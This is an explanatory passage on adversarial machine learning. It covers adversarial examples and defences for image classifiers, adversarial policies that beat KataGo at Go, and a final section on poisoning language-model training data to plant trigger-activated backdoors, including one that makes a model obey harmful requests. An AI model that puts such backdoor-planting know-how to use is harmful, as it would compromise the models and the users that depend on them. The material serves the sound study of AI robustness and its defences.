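A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If a linear classifier's weights all have size 0.01 and each value changes by 8/255, the score moves by $3{,}072\times 0.01\times 8/255\approx 0.96$ when every change pushes it in the same direction. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by $\sqrt{3{,}072}\times 0.01\times 8/255\approx 0.017$. The aligned change moves the score about 55 times as far, although no single value changes more. If the score was 0.5 in favour of the right class, a probability of 62%, an aligned change against that class lowers the probability to 39%.

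A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance it may be close to it. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore used the gradient of the loss $J$ in place of the weights:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y))$$

A single gradient calculation is enough to find such a change. On handwritten digits, changing pixel values by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 made one network misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6%, though people can still read the digits. Training the network on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped. The error rate under attack was still 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. A likely reason is that random noise rarely lines up with the network's weights.

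The calculation shows that small changes can add up, but a real signal spread over 3,072 values adds up too. It doesn't explain why training fails to find weights that give the right class a much larger margin.

### Too little data, or features that people cannot see

One explanation is that a classifier needs more data to be robust than to be accurate. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 numbers, each of which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 4. An attacker can shift every number up or down by 0.5. A classifier that uses the values of a single training example as its weights labels about 99.9% of unaltered images correctly, but only about 2% of attacked ones. Most of each weight is noise, whose effects largely cancel out on new images, but an attacker can choose the shifts so that those effects add up. Averaging the weights over ten examples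 reduces the noise and raises accuracy under attack to about 99.8%.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that, in the mathematical model it studies, the extra data needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of values in each input, whatever the training algorithm.

More data alone has helped real networks only slightly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, while a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. This is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' result, which is about how much data robustness requires. Ordinary training doesn't optimize for robustness,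 so extra data need not improve it much.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Images may contain patterns that help predict the label but are too faint for people to see. Ordinary training rewards a network for using these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with tiny changes. The patterns resemble the shortcuts in X-ray classifiers, except that they also work on new images from the same source.

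Researchers altered each training image slightly so that a network would assign it a wrong label, and then gave it that label. A picture of a dog that the network mistook for a cat was labeled "cat" in the new training set. To a person, almost every label in this set was wrong. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing gives 10%. In a stricter version, each class always received the same wrong label, so any visible feature the network learned would point to the wrong answer on the test. The network trained on that version still classified 43.7% correctly. The tiny changes must therefore have contained information useful for classifying real images.

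The journal *Distill* published several replies in 2019. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks. A network trained on those images and their wrong labels learned almost nothing about normal images, so some adversarial examples come from flaws in one particular network. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from unaltered images labelled with another network's mistakes. The new network in the relabelling experiment may therefore have been partly copying the first one. But it could learn about real images from the first network's mistakes only if those mistakes followed patterns in real images, so much of the original argument still holds.

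### Features stored on top of one another

Recent work looks for the cause in how networks store features. A network often represents more features than it has numbers to store them in. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers. Each feature has a direction $v_i$ in this space, and 1,000 directions cannot all be perpendicular in 512 dimensions, so some must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and the directions have length 1, reading off feature $j$ gives

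$$v_j\cdot\sum_i a_i v_i = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The last term is interference from the other features. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), it usually stays small because a natural image activates few features at once, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. Small overlaps between features then add up inside the network, as small changes to pixels do in the input. If a hundred features each overlap with "ostrich" by 0.05, activating them all at a strength of 0.2 adds 1.0 to the ostrich reading, as much as a fully present ostrich feature would.

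*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) compared an ordinary network with one trained to resist attack and found about twice as much interference in the ordinary one. This matches what the explanation predicts, but such training also changes many other things in a network.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for why small changes can fool a classifier. They collected images that a network assigned to a class with over 90% confidence and measured how many independent directions these images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the class. If the images that a network classifies as cats vary in nearly every direction, any picture is close to one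 of them. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions were harder to attack, but even the most robust had about 250.

However, that correlation may partly result from how the researchers found the images. They started from random noise and changed it until the network became confident. A network that is easy to fool becomes confident after only a small change, so its images stay close to random noise, which varies in every direction.

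These explanations are largely compatible. The relabelling experiment gives the most direct evidence because Ilyas and colleagues controlled what the new network could learn from. The evidence for superposition and the geometric account comes mainly from comparing networks that were already trained.

### Adversarial training

The most successful practical defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. It minimises the same worst-case risk as in the spam filter example, but here the attacker may add any change $\delta$ that moves no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$:

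$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the developer approximates it with an attack. A typical attack takes ten small steps along the sign of the gradient, trimming any change larger than $\varepsilon$ after each step. The outer step then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images.

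Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mix of normal digits and digits altered by a one-step attack. Its error rate under the same attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. If networks were linear over such short distances, one step would find the worst change. But networks trained this way can suddenly lose their resistance to attacks with several steps while still resisting the one-step attack. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, suggests that near-linearity is only part of the explanation.

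Attacks with several steps avoid most of this trouble but take more computation. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Researchers are still trying to make the faster version reliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs, and a safeguard that prevented this in all four runs tested. With the safeguard, a small network reached 50.45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, though a slower method with several steps still did better.

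Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on normal images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The last column of this table covers only models for which he could find the accuracy of exactly the same design after ordinary training:

| Images | Largest change per value | Average accuracy, normal images | Average accuracy under attack | Loss on normal images, same design |
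|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Such a loss would follow from the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, because a network that stops using faint but predictive patterns has less information. But the comparison does not isolate this cause, because the robust and ordinary models often also differ in training data and settings.

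### Progress on the leaderboard

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, an ordinary network scores 0%. A well-known adversarially trained model from 2018 scores 44.04%, the best from 2020 scores 65.87%, and the current leader, which Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, scores 73.71%. Larger networks and millions of artificially generated training images account for much of the progress. On CIFAR-100, the leader scores only 42.66%.

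In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 list had no entries from after 2024. This may mean progress has slowed, or only that the list is out of date. As of February 2026, nobody had changed RobustBench's code for 11 months.

The leading robust model is right on 93.68% of normal images. The best ordinary models reach 99.5%, so the robust model makes more than 12 times as many mistakes on these images. The ordinary network on the same list scores only about a point higher than the robust model, but it is much smaller and was trained without generated images.

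Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how far this approach could go. They trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of generated data and fitted a formula to the loss. With perfect generated images, it is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. The fit implies that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Matching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their best model took more than $10^{21}$. An extrapolation that far beyond the data is very uncertain, and a better training method could change it, but it makes success through scale alone look unlikely.

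### When people are fooled too

Some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong. Three people classified these images and were right on about 64%. Assuming they would also have been right on every image the model got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%. Using these answers and those of GPT-4, the researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the object was no longer recognisable or the picture now seemed to show something else. Excluding these images raises the model's accuracy to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

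The remaining gap is 17 points, so invalid images explain only part of the model's errors. The three people also belonged to the research team, and the attack had targeted the model, not them.

A model can resist small changes to an image and still classify images differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which the two disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two answers. The four classifiers matched a person's choice only 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other people matched it about 86% of the time.

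The first figure sounds worse than it is. When two classifiers give opposite answers and a person must choose one of them, exactly one classifier agrees with the person, so the average has to be about 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. That gap is real, but the pictures were chosen to be difficult for similar models.

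### Why many published defences failed

Researchers have published many other defences that seemed to work and later failed. They had usually seemed to work because they were tested against weak attacks. A poor attack can fail even when the model is vulnerable, so accuracy under any particular attack is only an upper limit on the model's true robustness.

Gradient-based attacks are easy to disrupt by accident. If a defence rounds off pixel values before classifying an image, tiny changes have no effect on the output almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But the images that fool the classifier may be just as close to the original as before, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can look for them in another way. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

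In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on disrupted gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although most of the defences' developers had already attempted an adaptive attack. Designing a good adaptive attack takes effort, and developers have little incentive to break their own defence.

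A standard set of attacks helps, but researchers can end up designing defences that happen to resist those particular attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, therefore invited outsiders to submit attacks adapted to each defence, and the leaderboard ranks defences by their lowest known accuracy under attack. These attacks lowered one entry's accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20% and another's from 18.50% to 7.40%. MeanSparse, which modifies the leading model, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but ranks second because an attack adapted to it lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. Three other published defences score below 0.3% even under the standard attacks.

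### Randomised smoothing

A robustness certificate avoids this problem, since it is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a given prediction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed how to get one for large networks in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least $p_A>\tfrac12$ under the noise, it stays the same for every change $\delta$ with

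$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The worst possible case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. There, the change lowers the answer's probability from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which is still above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $R$.

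With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, the radius is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$. This allows a change of about 3/255 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. A change of 8/255 to every value has a length of 1.74, and the radius would reach that only if the classifier gave the same answer on 99.975% of noisy copies.

The developer can only estimate $p_A$ from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the developer can claim a radius of $2.46\,\sigma$ with 99.9% confidence. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times the computation but raises the radius only to $3.81\,\sigma$, even if all of them get the same answer. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the images harder to classify.

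On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. Each image has 150,528 values, so a change of that length, spread evenly, alters each value by about a third of one brightness level. The certificate also covers changing a single value by half the brightness range. It does not cover a large sticker, a rotation or a crop, which usually change the pixels far more. A wrong prediction can also have a large radius, so a certificate does not show that the answer is right.

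### What real attackers do

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the field has moved on to much harder problems without solving the simple one it started with. For images, researchers can define exactly which changes an attacker may make and which answer is correct, and they can use gradients to build a strong attack. With chatbots, people disagree about what counts as a harmful answer, and an attacker can write almost anything. Automated searches also work less well over text than over pixels, so a failed attack is even weaker evidence that a defence works. They warn that another decade of work may bring little real progress.

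Critics of the research on images object that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes tiny. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, add a border or try a different picture, as long as the result still serves their purpose. The makers of the phishing pages in the NIST report worked in much the same way.

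The objection is a good reason not to treat a high RobustBench score as evidence of security, but a weaker reason to ignore a low one. An attacker who can make any change up to some visible size can also make tiny ones, so a defence that fails against tiny changes also fails against this stronger attacker. Withstanding tiny changes is not enough to show that a defence would withstand a sticker. Attacks with tiny changes are more plausible where a person also looks at the image, because that person might notice a visible change.

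### What a developer could show under EU law

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 5 of the article names adversarial examples and data poisoning, and requires measures against them "where appropriate". The instructions for use must also state the system's accuracy, according to the summary on the European Commission's Article 15 page.

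The EU Artificial Intelligence Act doesn't say how accurate a system must be under attack, or how large a change to the input it must withstand. An accuracy of 73.71% under attack on CIFAR-10 wouldn't show whether a system that reads passports or X-rays is robust enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in the Act's provisions and discusses what future standards and benchmarks will have to settle.

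The *Article 15* page from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, suggests documented error rates, reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions, and cybersecurity tests as ways to demonstrate compliance. For an image classifier, a convincing file would begin with a threat model that covers who might attack and what they would gain. It would compare the classifier's accuracy on normal images and under attack with that of an ordinarily trained model, so that a reader can see how much accuracy on normal images is lost to the protection. People who did not build the defence should have attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, using crops and stickers as well as tiny changes. If the developer has a certificate, the file should explain its radius in terms of changes that a reader can picture. The file also needs separate evidence against poisoning, covering where the training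 data came from and who could alter them, because a certificate for altered inputs can be valid even if the training data were poisoned.

The duty applies to developers from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. It applies from 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

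## A Go program above human level that loses to a simple strategy

The board game Go offers a way to test whether the weaknesses of image classifiers disappear once a system is good enough at its task. The best Go programs are far stronger than any person, and in every game they face an opponent who is trying to beat them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The opponent won 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to human amateurs.

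In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the whole group. Losing a large group usually means losing the game.

KataGo's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo then searches through likely moves and replies, using the network to rate the positions it reaches. The amount of search is measured in visits, each of which adds roughly one position. Without search, KataGo plays like a weak professional, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it is above human level with more than 128 visits per move. It learned by self-play. The program played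 games against itself, and training adjusted the network to match the search results and game outcomes.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues trained a much smaller network only on games against fixed copies of KataGo. This attacker could query KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's parameters. It first played weak early versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to KataGo with more search.

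The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass. People then agree which stones are hopelessly surrounded and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules used here, those stones stay on the board and can stop the surrounding area from counting as territory, so KataGo lost games that people would probably have scored as wins for KataGo.

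KataGo had trained on variants of these rules, and its options for human-style play were off, so some readers were wrong to suspect that it was following human custom. But the trick stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits per move, so we can learn little from it about the program at full strength.

The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing early, which made the first attacker lose every game, and trained a second one. It found a different strategy, which depends on capturing a large ring of stones and also works against the unmodified KataGo:

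| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The win rate at that level comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% would be remarkable against a program this strong.

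Training the attacker took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on one V100 chip, or 14% of the computing that the researchers estimate was used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The attacker played poorly against people. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server, its rank was typical of a novice.

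The strategy is simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough of an advantage for a human professional to beat practically anyone. He beat Leela Zero, another program above human level, as well. The attacker itself won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero without training against it.

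### What goes wrong with rings of stones

The attacker places a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside until it can fill the ring's last liberties and capture it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group to make room inside, but it plays elsewhere.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. The attacker began to surround the ring at move 74, and KataGo could still have saved it until move 189. Even someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the right move. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and drops sharply shortly before the capture, often only one move earlier.

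David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts the ring's liberties more than once. Each layer of the network passes information between nearby points. In a ring, information can travel all the way round to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties again. If a ring has four liberties left and the network counts them three times, it will evaluate the ring as if it had twelve and were in no immediate danger.

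Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape matters by changing the colour of a single stone so that the ring was broken. This hardly affected the score and didn't change the best moves or the safety of any group, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. In layer 26 of the network, two or three of the 256 channels (grids with one number per point on the board) responded strongly to the change. This is good evidence that the ring shape causes the error, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties repeatedly. The error may arise in an earlier layer and only become visible in layer 26.

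### Why self-play rarely corrects the mistake

KataGo trains on games against itself, and rings are very uncommon in normal play. When one does appear, both players use the same network. If that network rates the ring as safe, it also gives a low probability to the moves that would attack it. The ring then survives, and training reinforces the rating.

KataGo makes some random moves in training, but these are unlikely to form a long plan. Suppose that each of its 57 million training games offered one chance to capture a ring, and that the capture required ten moves that the network rated as poor. If KataGo made each of those moves 10% of the time, the full sequence would occur once in ten billion chances, and the chance of it occurring even once in training would be about 0.6%. The attacker could find the sequence because its training rewarded whatever beat KataGo, and it could improve gradually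 against weaker versions of KataGo.

In theory, some idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo was trained with a network of limited size and a limited number of games, so that guarantee does not apply to it.

### Why more search helps only in part

Search could correct the network's mistake by looking ahead to the capture. But the network also decides where the search looks. When it is KataGo's turn, each step of the search picks the move $c$ with the highest value of

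$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(c)}$$

where $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated chance of winning over the positions examined after $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the probability the network gives to $c$, $n(c)$ is the number of visits $c$ has received, $N$ is the total over all moves and $\alpha$ is a constant. If the network rates every position as a 99% win, the first term is the same for all moves, and the visits end up roughly proportional to $\pi(c)$. A move that would save the ring but has a probability of 0.1% then gets about four of 4,096 visits. The search also has no reason to prefer it, because positions after a blunder still look like 99% wins until the search gets close to the capture.

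With more visits, the search reaches the capture more often. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win with about 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But attackers can respond with longer traps. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win when the attacker had been trained against little search, and 8.4 moves after it when the attacker had been trained against much more. If three moves are worth considering at each turn, looking six moves ahead means checking 729 sequences, and looking eight ahead means checking 6,561. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it did not find the right move even with a billion visits.

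### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested three ways of fixing the problem. They trained new attackers against each defended program. The last column includes the cost of any earlier attacker that the new one started from:

| Program | Attacker | Search per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost, relative to the program's |
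|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | Original ring attacker | 4,096 visits | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | "Gift" attacker | 512 visits | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | New ring attacker | 4,096 visits | 75% | 9% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 visits | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 visits | 42% | 26% |
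| Same | Separately trained attacker | 512 visits | 81% | 5% |
| New program with a transformer network | Adapted ring attacker | 65,536 visits | 78% | 467% |

The original attacker's share is 10% here instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of KataGo's training cost.

KataGo's developer had introduced the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of self-play games started from positions in which a ring attack was under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. But new attackers found rings of other shapes, and one found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recover because a rule forbids repeating positions. After the developer added examples of these attacks to the training, one attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91%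 to zero. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older attacker to the improved KataGo. This took 293 chip-days, or 0.7% of the computation used to train KataGo by then, and produced the 75% and 56% in the table.

In May 2024 the KataGo project also began releasing larger, stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not test, so their results don't show whether current versions have the same weakness.

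The second defence is a form of adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo on a mix of 18% games against the latest attacker and 82% self-play, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version was harder to beat when it searched deeply. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, the defence weakened KataGo's ordinary play, and the undefended version beat the final one in 66% of games. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited the number of rounds.

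These results suggest that the rarity of rings in self-play is only part of the problem. After nine rounds, KataGo had trained on many games in which a ring decided the result, yet it could still be beaten with slightly different rings. The differences hardly matter to a person. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular shapes without learning a rule that covers them all.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs probably all used convolutional networks, whose layers combine information from neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. *Vision transformer*, a page on the researchers' website, rates the program "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits. The program had the same weakness, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. But the comparison is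 limited, because the new program had much less training than KataGo and adapting the attacker took 73% as much computation as training the program. Tseng and colleagues also mention a hybrid of the two network types that resisted a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network, though not completely.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause because the vulnerable programs were all trained that way. This inference is reasonable, but they did not test a strong program trained differently. One option is to train against a varied population of opponents, which might find such attacks without anyone designing them.

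### Strong on average, weak in the worst case

Let $W(\pi,\sigma)$ be the share of games that program $\pi$ wins against opponent $\sigma$. Its average-case and worst-case strength are then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim D}\,[W(\pi,\sigma)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\sigma W(\pi,\sigma)$$

where $D$ is the distribution of opponents it usually meets. Ratings measure the first quantity. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits has a rating about 655 points above the top human player's, which corresponds to winning about 98% of games against that player. The attacker provides an upper limit on the second quantity. With 4,096 visits, which makes KataGo stronger still, its worst-case win rate is at most 2.7%.

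Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Years of good results against normal opponents were therefore poor evidence of how the program would do against someone looking for its weaknesses.

People have exploitable habits too, so perfect worst-case performance may be too strict a standard. Tseng and colleagues use a lower one, which they call human robustness. A program fails it if a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, could take over at some moments and consistently and deliberately get a much better result. KataGo fails even this test, since an amateur can find the right response to the attacks almost every time. The comparison with people is still not quite fair, because nobody has trained an attacker on a million games against one person. That person would also learn from losing,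 while KataGo stayed the same throughout each attack.

Unlimited practice is the attacker's biggest advantage in Go. Someone trying to get past a bank's fraud detector could hardly make a million attempts without the bank noticing, and the bank could change the detector in the meantime. But an attacker can sometimes practise on a public system and use the result elsewhere, as Pelrine did when he beat a program whose network he could not inspect. The automated attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, which suggests that a strategy transfers much less well without a person to adapt it. Go also limits attackers to legal moves, a restriction that many real systems don't have.

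## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

KataGo's opponents exploited an existing weakness, but someone who can add material to a model's training data can create a new one. Language models are an obvious target for such data poisoning because developers train them on huge amounts of public web text, and almost anyone can publish on the web. Poisoning can create a backdoor, which stays inactive until its trigger appears in the input.

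Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents were enough to poison a model at every size they tried. They were testing researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control some share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because 0.1% of a larger dataset is more text.

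### Training 72 poisoned models

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch. They gave each about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word), a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half as much text and on twice as much, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. For each of the eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, and they trained each version three times.

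The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it during training. Their measure was perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. The models continued 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the output had clearly deteriorated.

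With 100 documents the attack failed at every size, and with 250 it worked at every size. The last column of this table gives approximate values from the charts published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Increase in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
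| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model was the least affected, even though they made up a larger share of its training data than of any other model's. If that share had determined the outcome, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to be affected as much as the smallest was by 250. With 500, the effect was similar across all four model sizes. The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text the models were trained on in between.

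### Why the count can matter more than the share

A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to correct what the model learns about it. Suppose a single parameter $w$ links the trigger to gibberish. Let $t$ be 1 if a document contains the trigger and 0 if not, let $y$ be 1 if gibberish follows and 0 if not, and let $p$ be the model's probability of gibberish. With the usual loss, one training step changes $w$ by

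$$\Delta w = \eta\,(y-p)\,t$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. A clean document has $t=0$ and leaves $w$ unchanged, whether there are a million such documents or a billion. Each poisoned document raises $w$ by $\eta(1-p)$. The final value therefore depends on the number of poisoned documents and not on the size of the dataset.

An ordinary phrase would make a poor trigger in this model, because clean documents would contain it too. Each of the $m$ clean documents with the phrase lowers $w$ by $\eta p$, and these decreases balance the increases from the $k$ poisoned documents when $p = k/(k+m)$. With 250 poisoned documents and 10,000 clean ones that contain the phrase, the probability of gibberish settles at 2.4%. With ten times as much clean text it drops to 0.25%, so the poisoned share of the data does matter in this case.

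A real network uses the same parameters for many purposes, so training on clean text can weaken the link as a side effect. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset some of the dilution.

The explanation is consistent with a result about poison that has no trigger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how much worse models predicted clean text when a share $\epsilon$ of their training tokens was corrupt. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly $C\epsilon^a$, with $C$ and $a$ fitted to the data, so the damage depended on the share. This corruption competes directly with the clean text, whereas almost no clean text competes with a rare trigger.

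### Fine-tuning, and how the backdoors faded

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with other behaviours. They took a version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. Putting many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs several successive updates to learn the link.

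Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, gave similar results. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, to obey harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. In a test of language switching on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate mattered more, and reducing it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The one-parameter model correctly predicts an increase, but its estimate of sixteenfold is too high because the model is too simple.

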